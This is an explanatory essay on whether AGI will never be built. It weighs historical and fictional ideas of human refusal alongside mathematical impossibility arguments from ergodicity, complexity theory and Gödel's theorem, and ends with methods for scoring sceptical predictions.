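# Will AGI Never Be Built? How to Evaluate Arguments from Impossibility and from Natural Human Opposition

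## What is claimed, and how the argument breaks into steps

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do the full range of intellectual work humans can do. Several large AI companies are trying to build one, but many people think they never will. Some think no computer could have general intelligence. Others think the goal is too far off, or that present methods do not lead to it. Still others expect the public to stop it, because they believe people instinctively reject artificial minds. All of them might say that AGI will never exist, but their reasons are unrelated, so evidence against one view may not count against the others.

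### What counts as AGI

If AGI is defined loosely, either side can claim to be right. An essayist at The Hinternet, an online magazine, argued that AGI is impossible, taking AGI to mean a system that can perform any intellectual task a human can. Under that definition, counterexamples are easy to find, such as a secret ritual that one healer performs in the mountains of Madagascar, or the private language of a couple in their bedroom. No machine knows these things, but almost no human does either. After readers objected, the essayist conceded that AGI's defenders mean a system that could in principle *learn* any such task. It need not already know Karakalpak, a language of Central Asia, as long as it could work the language out on meeting it, as a human linguist would. The essayist also admitted to letting the word "intellectual" drop out of the argument, which then covered anything people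 do.

Sceptics can set the bar even higher. In *Artificial General Intelligence as an Idol for Destruction*, William Dembski requires a machine to match and then exceed all human cognitive ability. *AGI isn't close*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, requires programmers to supply emotions, creativity, free will and consciousness. There is no agreed test for free will, even in humans, so a sceptic who holds to that definition never has to concede that AGI has been built, whatever a machine does.

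Enthusiasts make the opposite mistake. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) objects that each new large language model (the kind of system behind today's chatbots) is released with a table of benchmark scores, and that people take rising scores as a sign that general intelligence is near. If AGI just means doing well on whichever test is current, the next release can always count as AGI. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) suggests that experts predict different dates for AGI partly because they don't agree on what they are predicting.

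"The full range of intellectual work humans can do" falls between these extremes. It covers the mental work a capable person could learn to do. It leaves out consciousness and feeling. These may matter a great deal morally, but a machine might do a chemist's job well without them. The definition still doesn't specify whether the machine has to match an average worker or the best one alive, and anyone who predicts that AGI will or will not arrive should settle that first.

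### Three meanings of "will not be built"

The boldest reading of "AGI will never be built" is that AGI *cannot* exist. *Why machines will still not rule the world* argues that AGI is "not merely distant or difficult" but impossible, because producing it would require modelling systems that mathematics cannot adequately model. If this impossibility argument is sound, money, effort and public opinion make no difference. An error in the proof would defeat the argument, and a single working AGI would refute its conclusion.

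Practical scepticism is more modest. It allows that AGI may be possible in principle but denies that known methods will reach it, or that anyone will reach it within a stated time. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) collects many examples in a survey of the reasons people give for not worrying about AI. Some sceptics put superintelligent machines hundreds or thousands of years away. The writer Erik Larson sees no clear path from present techniques and thinks researchers have neglected the hard work in favour of practical applications. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy oppose these arguments and sort them by the kind of mistake they find in each, but they rightly put claims of flat impossibility under a separate heading. Practical scepticism does not support the word "never", because even if language models will not lead to AGI, a different method might do so in a hundred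 years.

The refusal argument is that even if AGI is within reach, people will oppose it and prevent it from being built. The evidence for this comes from psychology, politics and history. The prediction may also affect the choices of the people it is about, since they may hear it. Opponents of AI who become convinced that refusal is certain have less reason to organise, which makes refusal less likely.

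People do mix these claims. Dembski argues that AGI is "inherently unattainable" and also calls on readers to destroy the AGI "idol". These positions are consistent because his target is the belief in AGI and what he thinks it does to those who hold it. But the call to destroy the idol adds nothing to the case that AGI will never exist, since an impossible technology doesn't need to be banned. The problem comes when a speaker who is losing the argument about impossibility switches to "people would never stand for it anyway" without giving separate evidence for it.

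### Where the idea of refusal comes from

The idea is older than the computer. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius" and written by Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer who later became a novelist. Butler applied the theory of evolution to machinery. He argued that simple levers had developed into steamships much as simple organisms had developed into animals, with human selection in place of natural selection, and that people were making their own successors. He predicted that machines would one day keep humans as humans keep horses and dogs, and would on the whole treat them kindly. He then called for "war to the death" against every kind of machine. TechSpot, a technology news site, suggests this may be the first published argument for halting technology to prevent machines from dominating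 humanity.

Butler ends the letter by replying to anyone who objects that destroying the machines is impossible as things stand. He says the objection itself proves that our servitude has begun.

Butler recalled in the *Preface to the Revised Edition* that this letter was the first part of the novel *Erewhon* (1872) he wrote. In the novel, a professor's treatise convinces a whole country that machines will supplant the human race. The Erewhonians outlaw further invention and destroy all machinery that has not been in use for more than 271 years, a cut-off reached after a series of compromises. By the time the narrator arrives, hardly anyone breaks the law. Their refusal succeeds, but it comes from the treatise's argument rather than from instinct. In the 1863 letter, Butler describes humanity as "infatuated" with its machines.

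Butler was also joking. In a letter to Charles Darwin of 11 May 1872, he called the theory "obviously absurd" and said he had developed it for fun, to show how plausible an ingenious writer can make an absurd proposition look. The satire is therefore not evidence that people in the 1860s feared thinking machines, though its argument could still be sound.

Isaac Asimov coined the term "Frankenstein complex" for the fear that artificial beings will turn on their makers. According to the roboticist Robin Murphy in Robohub's *The original “I, Robot” had a Frankenstein complex* (2022), Asimov was responding to Eando Binder's "I, Robot", a 1939 story that began a series about a robot named Adam Link. In jail, Link comes across Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* and realises why everyone treats him so badly. Asimov's characters regard the complex as a neurosis. They say people gained the confidence to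 overcome it from the Three Laws of Robotics, built-in rules that among other things forbid a robot to harm a human. Murphy distinguishes the complex from the uncanny valley, the hypothesis that things which look almost but not quite human cause unease. A person with a Frankenstein complex expects intelligent robots to rebel whatever they look like. Murphy adds that people endlessly debate whether humans really have such a complex.

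Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965) imagines a more thorough ban. Ray Blank, in *Sci Phi Journal*, describes a civilisation that travels between the stars but forbids building machines that think, and whose people don't own even a pocket calculator. The ban began with the "Butlerian Jihad", a campaign to destroy thinking machines, and Blank traces Herbert's inspiration to Butler's novel. *Dune* fits the refusal argument poorly, though, because in the story's history people built the machines before destroying them.

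The AI researcher Hugo de Garis turned the idea into a forecast in *The Artilect War* (2008). He expects humanity to divide late in this century over whether to build "artilects", or godlike artificial intellects. "Terrans" will reject artilects "viscerally" and organise to prevent them, while "Cosmists" will want to build them as the next step in evolution. A third camp, the "Cyborgs", will want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains, and the Terrans will treat them as Cosmists. De Garis expects that the Terrans will have to strike before the machines grow too powerful, and that the war will kill billions. He gets that figure by extending a curve of deaths in major wars from Napoleon onwards, which is weak evidence for it. In Vice's *How AI Kills with Professor Hugo de Garis*, he likens the hostility he expects to racism and calls it "species-ism".

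De Garis predicts that humanity will split over whether to build artilects, so an argument that relies on his Terrans, who oppose building them, must also account for his Cosmists, who favor it. On the Cosmist side he lists curiosity and striving, which he thinks are in our genes, so that it would "run counter to human nature" not to build. He adds the economic weight of a huge robot industry and the military rivalry between the United States and China. He never predicts that the Terrans will win. When he asks his lecture audiences whether humanity should build artilects, the vote usually falls between 60/40 and 40/60.

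### The refusal argument in four steps

No scholar seems to have stated the whole refusal argument, from human nature to a permanent ban. The philosopher Nick Bostrom comes nearest. In 2023 he told Florence Read of the magazine *UnHerd* that stigma might one day lead to a permanent ban on AI, a "permafrost" in which nobody ever develops it. He thought this unlikely, though less so than a year before, and he thought it would be a tragedy. He attributed the stigma to herd behaviour, with people rushing to say negative things about AI, and did not appeal to any inborn aversion. In the Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, he calls the question of whether to stop building AIs "somewhat idle", because the incentives are strong and the work involves many people in many fields around the world.

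Put together from these parts, and made as strong as they allow, the argument runs:

1. Humans are by nature averse to artificial minds.
2. The aversion becomes lasting, widespread opposition to AGI.
3. The opposition becomes restraint that binds every developer capable of building AGI.
4. The restraint holds.

If all four are true, nobody builds AGI.

Step 1 is a claim about psychology. If the aversion is part of human nature, it should appear early in life and in every culture, so experiments with children and comparisons between countries can test the claim directly. Old stories, such as *Frankenstein* and the legend of the golem, are less direct evidence. Some other reactions are easy to confuse with this aversion. The uncanny valley is a reaction to how a thing looks. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer a human's judgement to a machine's even when the machine's is more accurate.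 A person could have both reactions without objecting to the existence of an artificial mind.

Step 2 moves from how people feel about AI to what they do politically. People can dislike something and still accept it, as many do with needles when they get vaccinated. Surveys can show whether dislike of AI is widespread, and repeated surveys can show whether it lasts, but how people vote and whether they keep using AI products also matter. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, describes two pressures against restraint. Society may come to depend on AI, so that the most visible downsides of restraint keep growing. The public may also want more AI, for medical breakthroughs or companionship. Butler had already made the point about dependence in his closing twist in 1863.

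Polls about AI can mislead because of a selection effect, an error that arises when the cases someone examined were not a fair sample of all cases. If you ask the people eating in a restaurant whether the food is good, most will say yes, because those who disliked it have stopped coming. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* cites a poll by the website *Live Science* in which 46% of readers wanted AI development halted because of existential risks. Readers of a science website are not a fair sample of humanity, and neither are people who come to hear a lecture on the artilect war. The history of technology can mislead in the same way, because we still see the inventions that overcame resistance and easily forget the ones that were abandoned.

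Step 3 appears the hardest to establish, because it concerns every capable developer, while the first two steps concern people in general. Even if a large majority opposed AGI, one well-funded laboratory or defence ministry could still build it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) starts from this difficulty. It argues that prevention requires global enforcement, because anyone who built superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would threaten everyone. It also recommends cautious limits, since nobody knows where the dangerous threshold lies. The relevant evidence is laws, treaties and moratoria (temporary official halts), and above all whether they bind the developers with the most to gain.

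Step 4 adds the claim that prevention would be permanent. Even a ban on AGI that held for fifty years, though a remarkable achievement, would not establish this. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists regulation, deliberate slowdown and public backlash among the plausible influences on when advanced AI arrives, and notes that the philosopher David Chalmers discussed them in 2010. That claim is about delay. Permanent prevention would have to survive changes of government and, harder still, changes in technique. The proposed international agreement relies partly on restricting hardware, and it acknowledges that better algorithms could compensate for the restrictions. It also acknowledges that a different approach to AI that needed far less computing could defeat the agreement, possibly with little warning. Some evidence on how long prevention might last comes from past cases of technological restraint,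 meaning decisions to delay, limit or abandon a technology that someone could have developed and had reason to want.

The refusal argument can work without step 1, because opposition to AGI could have causes other than human nature. In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing expected great opposition to intelligent machines from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs. Bostrom's stampede is a social process. *From AGI to ASI* mentions accidents, which could provoke a backlash and then regulation. Some people oppose AGI because they have considered the risks and judged them too high. Any of these could lead to steps 2 to 4, so an experiment that found no inborn aversion would not refute the argument.

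The argument would be weaker without step 1, however. A worldwide and permanent restraint needs opposition that appears in every country and every generation, as an aversion rooted in human nature would. Fear for jobs may fade if the jobs survive. Alarm after an accident may last only a few years, and may never spread to a rival state that did not suffer the accident. A defender who gives up step 1 has to find another source of permanence, perhaps institutions that outlast the public mood that led people to found them.

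### The same premise, used to dismiss the fear

Other people accept that fear of AI is natural and conclude that everyone can ignore it. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) reports that Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, called the fear of machine intelligence a "Frankenstein complex". Asimov's term suits this argument because his characters treated the fear as a neurosis in need of a cure. Dismissing the fear this way is a debunking argument, meaning an argument that a belief is unjustified because of what caused people to hold it. It doesn't address whether the machines are dangerous.

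Two arguments use step 1 to reach opposite forecasts. In the refusal argument, natural fear is a political force that no developer can withstand. In the dismissal, it is nervousness that reassurance will settle. If the dismissers are right about how easily the fear subsides, step 2 fails, because the aversion never becomes lasting opposition. If the fear is not inborn, the dismissers' diagnosis is wrong, and those who predict refusal lose their best reason for thinking that refusal would be universal and permanent.

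## Checking a proof that AGI is impossible

The impossibility argument is the first one to check, since a sound proof would settle the question. Its proponents often claim to have a mathematical proof. Most readers can't check one line by line, but they seldom need to, because the weak point is usually an ordinary sentence connecting the mathematics to AI, which anyone can examine.

### Four checks

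Some proofs of impossibility are beyond dispute. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no computer program can correctly tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. This is the halting problem, and no faster computer will ever solve it. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, gathered dozens of impossibility results that bear on AI. They found that some were too specific to apply widely, or depended on unstated assumptions. Four checks help to find such assumptions:

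1. Find the formal statement, meaning the exact claim that the mathematics establishes.
2. Find the premise that links this claim to real machines.
3. Ask whether the proof would also rule out human intelligence. Humans exist, so a proof that did this would have a false premise somewhere.
4. Ask whether a machine would have to do the forbidden thing in order to match human performance.

The formal statement limits how strong the conclusion can be. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) sorts sceptical arguments by the kind of limit they invoke. Only uncomputability supports "never" without further argument, because no program can do an uncomputable task, however long it runs. A program could do an intractable task, but the time it needs quickly becomes impractical as the task gets larger. An unlearnable task is one that a machine can't learn from examples, though a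 programmer might still write the solution by hand.

The No Free Lunch theorems, which Brcic and Yampolskiy include in their survey, are a good test case. They show that if every possible learning problem is equally likely, all learning algorithms do equally well on average, so none beats guessing. This would rule out general learning by machines only if real problems were a random draw from all conceivable ones, and they aren't. In most conceivable worlds, unlike ours, the fact that bread fed you yesterday is no reason to expect it to feed you today. As Brcic and Yampolskiy note, some algorithms can do better than others once the problems have more structure. If the theorems did rule out learning in the real world, humans couldn't learn anything either. An AGI only has to learn the kinds of thing that humans learn, so the theorems, though true, are no obstacle to building one.

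### Landgrebe and Smith's argument from complex systems

The impossibility claim in *Why machines will still not rule the world* comes from Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith. In an early version, *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) argued that an AGI would have to be able to hold an open-ended conversation, and that for mathematical reasons no machine ever could. They wrote that conversations fit no known type of mathematical model and vary so much that nobody could collect enough of them to train a machine.

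A few years later, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith extended the argument from conversation to all of intelligence. They say that an AGI would need intelligence at least comparable to a human's, and that the only way to engineer that is to write software that emulates the human brain and nervous system. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour. They argue that nobody can build such a model of a complex system, by which they mean one that evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, depends on context and has no fixed set of possible states. Since the brain is a complex system, they conclude that AGI is impossible.

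They apply the conclusion even to machines with the general cognitive abilities of a crow, and they compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. They distinguish between what is impossible with today's technology, what would break the laws of physics, and what mathematics rules out. They mean mainly the last, and give the halting problem as an example.

### Ergodicity, and what follows from its absence

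The formal core of the argument is about ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at all cases at once. For a quantity X that changes over time, this means the time average (1/T)∫X(t)dt approaches the ensemble average E[X] as T grows. For example, over time each molecule in a bottle of still water is as likely as any other to turn up in any part of the bottle, so a long enough record of one molecule would represent them all.

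*Why machines will still not rule the world* borrows an example of a non-ergodic process from the economics literature. Suppose each round of a gamble multiplies your wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The ensemble average of the multiplier is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so the average wealth of a large crowd of players grows by 5% a round. But the wealth of a single player who wins as often as he loses is multiplied by an average of √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949 a round, a loss of about 5%. Suppose four players start with $100 each, and each gets a different one of the four possible sequences of wins and losses over two rounds. They end with $225, $90, $90 and $36. Their average wealth has risen to $110.25, but three of the four have lost money. After 100 rounds, the expected wealth is about 130 times the starting amount, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has about half a percent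 of that amount left.

Training a machine learning program adjusts it until its average error on a set of examples is small. Engineers then use that error to estimate how the program will do on new cases, and the estimate is sound if the new cases come from the same probability distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and the human environment are non-ergodic, so the data a program receives in use will always differ from its training data. If so, excellent results in training provide "no guarantee as to future performance".

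That is correct, but "no guarantee" does not mean "impossible". A doctor who trained in Buffalo has no guarantee of doing well in Lagos, but might do very well there. To reach their conclusion, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that every program fails badly enough on new data to fall short of a human. In 2019 they asserted something close to this, writing that a trained model would "compute undesired outputs" on data from a different distribution. The learning theory in the 2026 essay supports only the weaker claim that success on new data isn't guaranteed.

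The gamble also shows that a non-ergodic process can be easy to model. A few lines of arithmetic describe it completely, and a learner who recorded the multipliers instead of the wealth would find the same two values occurring equally often, however long the gamble ran. Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this objection and reply that the simple example doesn't generalise, because real complex systems lack recurrent patterns. But then their argument depends on that lack of patterns rather than on non-ergodicity, and they would need to show that human life lacks such patterns. It has plenty, including grammar, mealtimes and the rules of chess. No doubt much of it also never repeats, and we would need experiments to find out how much of that a machine could handle.

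One check is whether the argument would also rule out human intelligence, since people also have only a finite past to learn from and face a future that will differ from it. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. That may be true, but nothing in the mathematics explains why brains can do it and computers can't. Landgrebe and Smith are also strict materialists, so they accept that the brain is a physical system. By their own account, then, at least one physical system can cope with a non-ergodic world, and they need a separate reason why no computer could.

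### The universal approximation theorem and the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle

Their separate reason is that a computer can only run models, and nobody can obtain an adequate model of a brain. The 2026 essay defends this claim against two well-known results that seem to contradict it.

The first is the universal approximation theorem, which mathematicians proved in 1989. Given enough units, a neural network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded domain as closely as you like. If intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, a large enough network can represent it. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem shows only that a suitable network exists, not that training on finite data would ever find it. They're right, so the theorem doesn't prove that AGI is coming. They add that the theorem covers fixed functions on closed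 domains, and that human behaviour may not be a stable function at all, since the world keeps changing. This objection is less persuasive, because a function can take the date and the whole of the earlier conversation among its inputs, and so can give a different answer to the same question next week.

The second result, now known as the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, is a proposal, not a theorem. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate every finite physical system. The argument from it is that the brain is a finite physical system, so a computer could in principle simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith make three replies.

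They correctly point out that the principle is a conjecture about physics. They also say that the simulation would require the equations governing the brain and its exact starting state, which means the quantum state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and their surroundings. Nobody can measure that. This is a good objection to copying a particular person's brain particle by particle, but few people expect AGI to arrive that way. They then argue that even a perfect simulation of one brain would give only a single path through a non-ergodic system, and would be no better at forecasting an open environment. But every human being is also a single path, and a simulated chemist who could forecast only as well as a real one would still satisfy the definition of AGI.

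In these replies they concede a good deal. They say they do not claim that a complex system's dynamics would be uncomputable once known, and that the possibility of simulation in principle is compatible with the "in-practice unobtainability" of the models. The halting problem is different, because Turing proved that no program can solve it even in principle.

### Must a machine be perfect?

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, had already made this point. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) says "cannot" might mean either that we currently know no way to model complex systems or that there could not be a way. He says Landgrebe and Smith assert the second but support it with evidence for the first, without giving a proof like Turing's.

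Part of what they offer instead is an appeal to authority. They say that a mathematics able to model the mind would take discoveries more far-reaching than calculus, and that physicists of the rank of Feynman and Heisenberg concluded that no such advance was possible. Rapaport answers that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus either. He also shows that they miss alternatives in a simpler case. They state that there are three types of logic a computer can run, and he names three more, one of which was a subject of AI research at their shared university for some 40 years. And he quotes the textbook on complex systems that they rely on most, which rejects the view that such systems are incomprehensible and describes them as algorithmic.

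Rapaport also objects that AGI doesn't need a perfect model. Landgrebe and Smith write that inexact predictions are "insufficient" for a machine meant to replace humans at complex tasks, and that self-driving cars would need the reliability of a mathematical proof. Human drivers aren't that reliable, and a car that has fewer serious accidents than they do has matched them. Rapaport doubts, too, that an AGI must emulate a brain, which means going through the same steps, when it could simulate one by producing similar results in some other way. He likens the argument to saying that the only way to get to the moon is by ladder, and that no ladder is long enough.

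The demand for a complete model would also rule out too much. Landgrebe and Smith list the global climate among the systems that elude mathematical modelling, and turbulence is one of their book's standard examples. Yet meteorologists make useful forecasts of tomorrow's weather with imperfect models of a turbulent atmosphere. Rapaport points out that engineers built steam engines without being able to analyse them completely.

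The argument can also be checked against some direct evidence. The book says it is impossible even to begin collecting the data that would train a neural network to respond appropriately to any given conversation. By July 2023 Rapaport had written that ChatGPT arguably did respond appropriately, though he thought it understood nothing it produced. Defenders can reply that conversation without understanding doesn't count, but that is a different argument, and it gives up the claim that the data could not exist. In 2026 Landgrebe and Smith predict that properly designed tests will show that machines cannot cope with word sequences absent from their training material. This is already false if taken literally, since chatbots answer long questions from users, and almost any such question is a sequence nobody has written before. If the prediction is instead about really unfamiliar tasks, test results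 can confirm or refute it. Landgrebe and Smith accept that flaws in existing benchmarks would not prove AGI impossible.

Parts of their argument still hold. Nobody can copy a brain from measurements of its particles, good results in training don't guarantee good results in a changed world, and neither of the two results they attack shows that anyone will build an AGI. These may be good reasons for practical scepticism.

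### A theorem about learning from human data

Other sceptics concede much more about computers. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) grant that human thinking is a form of computation, which means that a program with human-like behaviour exists. But they deny that anyone could find it by machine learning in a reasonable time.

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She has as much error-free data as she can collect on what people do in different situations, and she can use any machine-learning method, present or future. Her task is to find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that behaves roughly like a human. If the task is intractable for her, they reason, it must be at least as hard for real engineers with messy data from the internet.

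The formal version sets a very low standard for "roughly human". Write B for the set of all available behaviours and B_s for those a human might show in situation s. The program A has to satisfy

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction on the right is the success rate of picking at random. With 1,000 behaviours available, of which 10 would be human-like, a random pick succeeds 1% of the time, and the program must beat 1% by a margin ε(n), where n is the length of the description the situation needs. The margin can be tiny, as long as it doesn't shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, only with a probability that meets the same condition. So Rapaport's complaint about perfection doesn't apply here. If the theorem applied to human behaviour, it would be infeasible to build even slightly human-like programs for complicated enough situations.

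The proof works by reduction, which means showing that anyone who could solve this problem quickly could also solve another that is known to be hard, here one called Perfect-vs-Chance. In Perfect-vs-Chance, you receive examples, each labeled 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and you have to find out which. If Ingenia had a fast learning method that always worked, you could give it the examples and check whether the resulting program did better than chance. But Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, and computer scientists generally believe that no fast method exists for any NP-hard problem. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that Ingenia has no such method either, and that a system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like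 a human mind.

Even if the proof were sound, it would show only that building AGI by learning from samples of human behaviour is intractable, not that AGI will never be built. It would also give no figure for how complicated a situation has to be before learning becomes hopeless.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Michael Guerzhoy (2024) of the University of Toronto argues that the proof fails at the link between the mathematics and human beings. The informal problem is about one distribution of data, which describes what people do in different situations. The reduction needs a learning method that works on any distribution that a computer can sample from in reasonable time. Van Rooij and colleagues use the same letter, D, for both. A distribution of the second kind might include labels produced by a cryptographic scrambling function,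 which nobody could learn to predict. Human behaviour is far more orderly. People playing chess, for instance, nearly always follow the rules. So the theorem is that no fast method can learn every distribution, and computer scientists have known something like that since the 1980s. It leaves open whether a fast method could learn human behaviour.

Guerzhoy supports this with a reductio. Every step of the proof still works if "human-like behaviour" is replaced with "sorting the pictures in ImageNet", a well-known collection of labelled photographs. The proof would then show that learning to sort those pictures is intractable, but machines learned to do it years ago. A defender might object that ImageNet pictures have a limited size, whereas intractability concerns what happens as problems grow. Guerzhoy's other example, telling dark images from bright ones, avoids this objection. A machine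 can easily learn to do this using average intensity, whatever the size of the image, yet the proof would make it intractable too.

He compares the mistake to calling a particular logic puzzle unsolvable in practice because puzzles of that type are NP-complete. Some puzzles of that type are easy because they have special structure. Learning systems can use structure too. Convolutional networks, for example, have built-in tendencies that suit natural images. Nobody has shown whether some other built-in tendency would suit human behaviour.

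Children learn a language and many social rules from a few years of examples, and on the view that van Rooij and colleagues grant, they do it by computation. The natural explanation is that evolution has equipped children to learn this sort of thing, so they don't start from nothing. But if you accept that explanation, you can't assume that a machine has to start from nothing.

A defender of the proof could argue that people can carry out any algorithm in their heads, so human behaviour includes the hard cases after all. Guerzhoy replies that human working memory is small. People usually need pen and paper to follow a long procedure, and learning becomes easier if the data includes the written steps. Some human actions would still be impossible for a machine to learn to predict, such as the output of someone who encrypts messages with a secret random key. But no other human could predict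 that output either, so an AGI wouldn't need to.

Van Rooij and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply. According to Guerzhoy, their paper and an online post by van Rooij both imply that one restriction on the distributions matters, namely that a computer must be able to sample from them. He answers that this restriction still allows any amount of data that no human would produce. Judging by what has been published so far, his objection succeeds. It doesn't show that human behaviour is learnable, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim that it does. He also agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. If someone found a precise mathematical description of human behaviour and proved that learning it was intractable, that would be a very serious result.

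### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The oldest of these arguments rests on the most secure mathematics, the first incompleteness theorem, which the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules that a machine could apply. For any formal system strong enough for basic arithmetic, one can construct a sentence about numbers, usually written G, that is true exactly when the system contains no proof of it. If the system is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, then it cannot prove G, so G is true.

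The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that this separates minds from machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in two books, starting in 1989. Suppose somebody claims that your mathematical ability is nothing more than a certain formal system F. You can construct the sentence G for F and see that it is true, but F can't prove it. So you can do something F can't, and the claim was wrong. The same reasoning works for any other system they propose, so you are not a machine of any kind.

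Gödel's theorem would limit humans as much as computers if humans were formal systems too. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026), an attempt to apply incompleteness to language models, accepts this and concedes that the limit is not special to those models. Lucas and Penrose need humans to escape the limit, so their whole argument depends on the step where you "see" that G is true.

The standard answer is that you can't see that G is true. Gödel's reasoning shows that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that conditional statement too. To have an advantage over F, you would have to know that F is consistent. That may be possible for a small textbook system, but F is supposed to reproduce everything a human mathematician can do, and it would be too complicated for anyone to check that it contained no contradiction. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't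 prove its own consistency. So if you were such a system, you couldn't prove yourself consistent, which is roughly the position people are in.

People may not be consistent anyway. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, spent years on a system of axioms that seemed obviously true to him, until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it in 1902. Penrose replies that mathematicians correct such errors, and that the argument is about what they could establish in principle if they made no mistakes. But knowing that this idealised mathematician never errs would mean knowing that F is consistent, and nobody has explained how we could know that. Gödel concluded more cautiously in 1951 that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that no human could ever solve. Lucas and Penrose haven't ruled out the second possibility, which they must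 do for their argument to work.

Suppose a human mathematician really could see the truth of a sentence that no consistent machine could prove. The theorem limits what consistent systems can prove, not what they can guess, so it does not apply in the same way to a machine that sometimes makes mistakes. Turing made much the same point in a lecture in 1947. Chemists, lawyers and ordinary working mathematicians also don't spend time certifying the Gödel sentence for a system as complicated as their own brain, and a machine could do all of their work without that ability. Gödel did establish that no consistent machine will ever prove every truth of arithmetic, but as far as anyone knows, no human will either.

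## Checking predictions that AGI is out of practical reach

A practical sceptic predicts that engineers will not manage to build something, and we can often wait to see whether they do. But people on both sides tend to decide what a prediction meant only after they know how it turned out, and by then almost anyone can claim to have been right.

### How to score a sceptical prediction

Before looking at the outcome, it helps to write down what counts as success under the prediction, what date it covers, and what result would show it to be wrong. All three are clear in "No AI system will reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025", but none are in "Chatbots will never really understand mathematics". A prediction of "never" can also turn out false, but there is no date on which anyone could say it had come true.

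Predictions should also be checked in their original wording, because later retellings can change them. Turing proposed a test in which judges chat by text and try to tell a machine from a human. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) gives his 1950 forecast as a 30% pass rate by 2000. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's lecture *Why Symbolic AI Failed* (1998) gives it as a machine "indistinguishable from a human" by 2000. A program could have done what Turing predicted and still failed by Dreyfus's version.

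Philosophical arguments are harder to check, and some may make no checkable prediction. John Searle argued that a program which only manipulates symbols understands nothing, however well it behaves, so even a machine that behaved exactly like a human would not refute him. Armstrong and Sotala suggest looking for the most reasonable claim about behaviour that an argument supports. From Lucas's argument about Gödel's theorem, for example, they extract the modest prediction that self-reference will cause problems in advanced AI that programmers will have to deal with, though Lucas might not accept this as his view. Armstrong and Sotala warn against using the method to weaken arguments you dislike or strengthen ones you like.

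If a sceptic gives a probability, we can also measure how wrong it was without arguing about what they meant. The Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) brought together experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events. AI systems performed at gold level in the Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the domain experts 8.6%. Their Brier scores were about 0.95 and 0.84, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. One question proves little, since things with a 2.3% chance happen about one time in 43.

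### Dreyfus's predictions

Dreyfus's own predictions can now be checked against sixty years of evidence. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, Dreyfus (1965) compared AI researchers to alchemists who distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and concluded that they would soon be making gold. He began with four predictions by Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI. Simon had said in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

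Dreyfus checked the progress reports against the facts. Simon and two colleagues had announced a program that played chess, but in its last official game, in 1960, it lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. A leading scientist had praised a geometry program for finding a proof that he said the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus traced the proof to Pappus, around 300 AD. Government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation without getting a system that worked well. In each case Dreyfus saw early success, then large claims, then unexpected difficulty. He was right to doubt Simon's chess prediction, which came true thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

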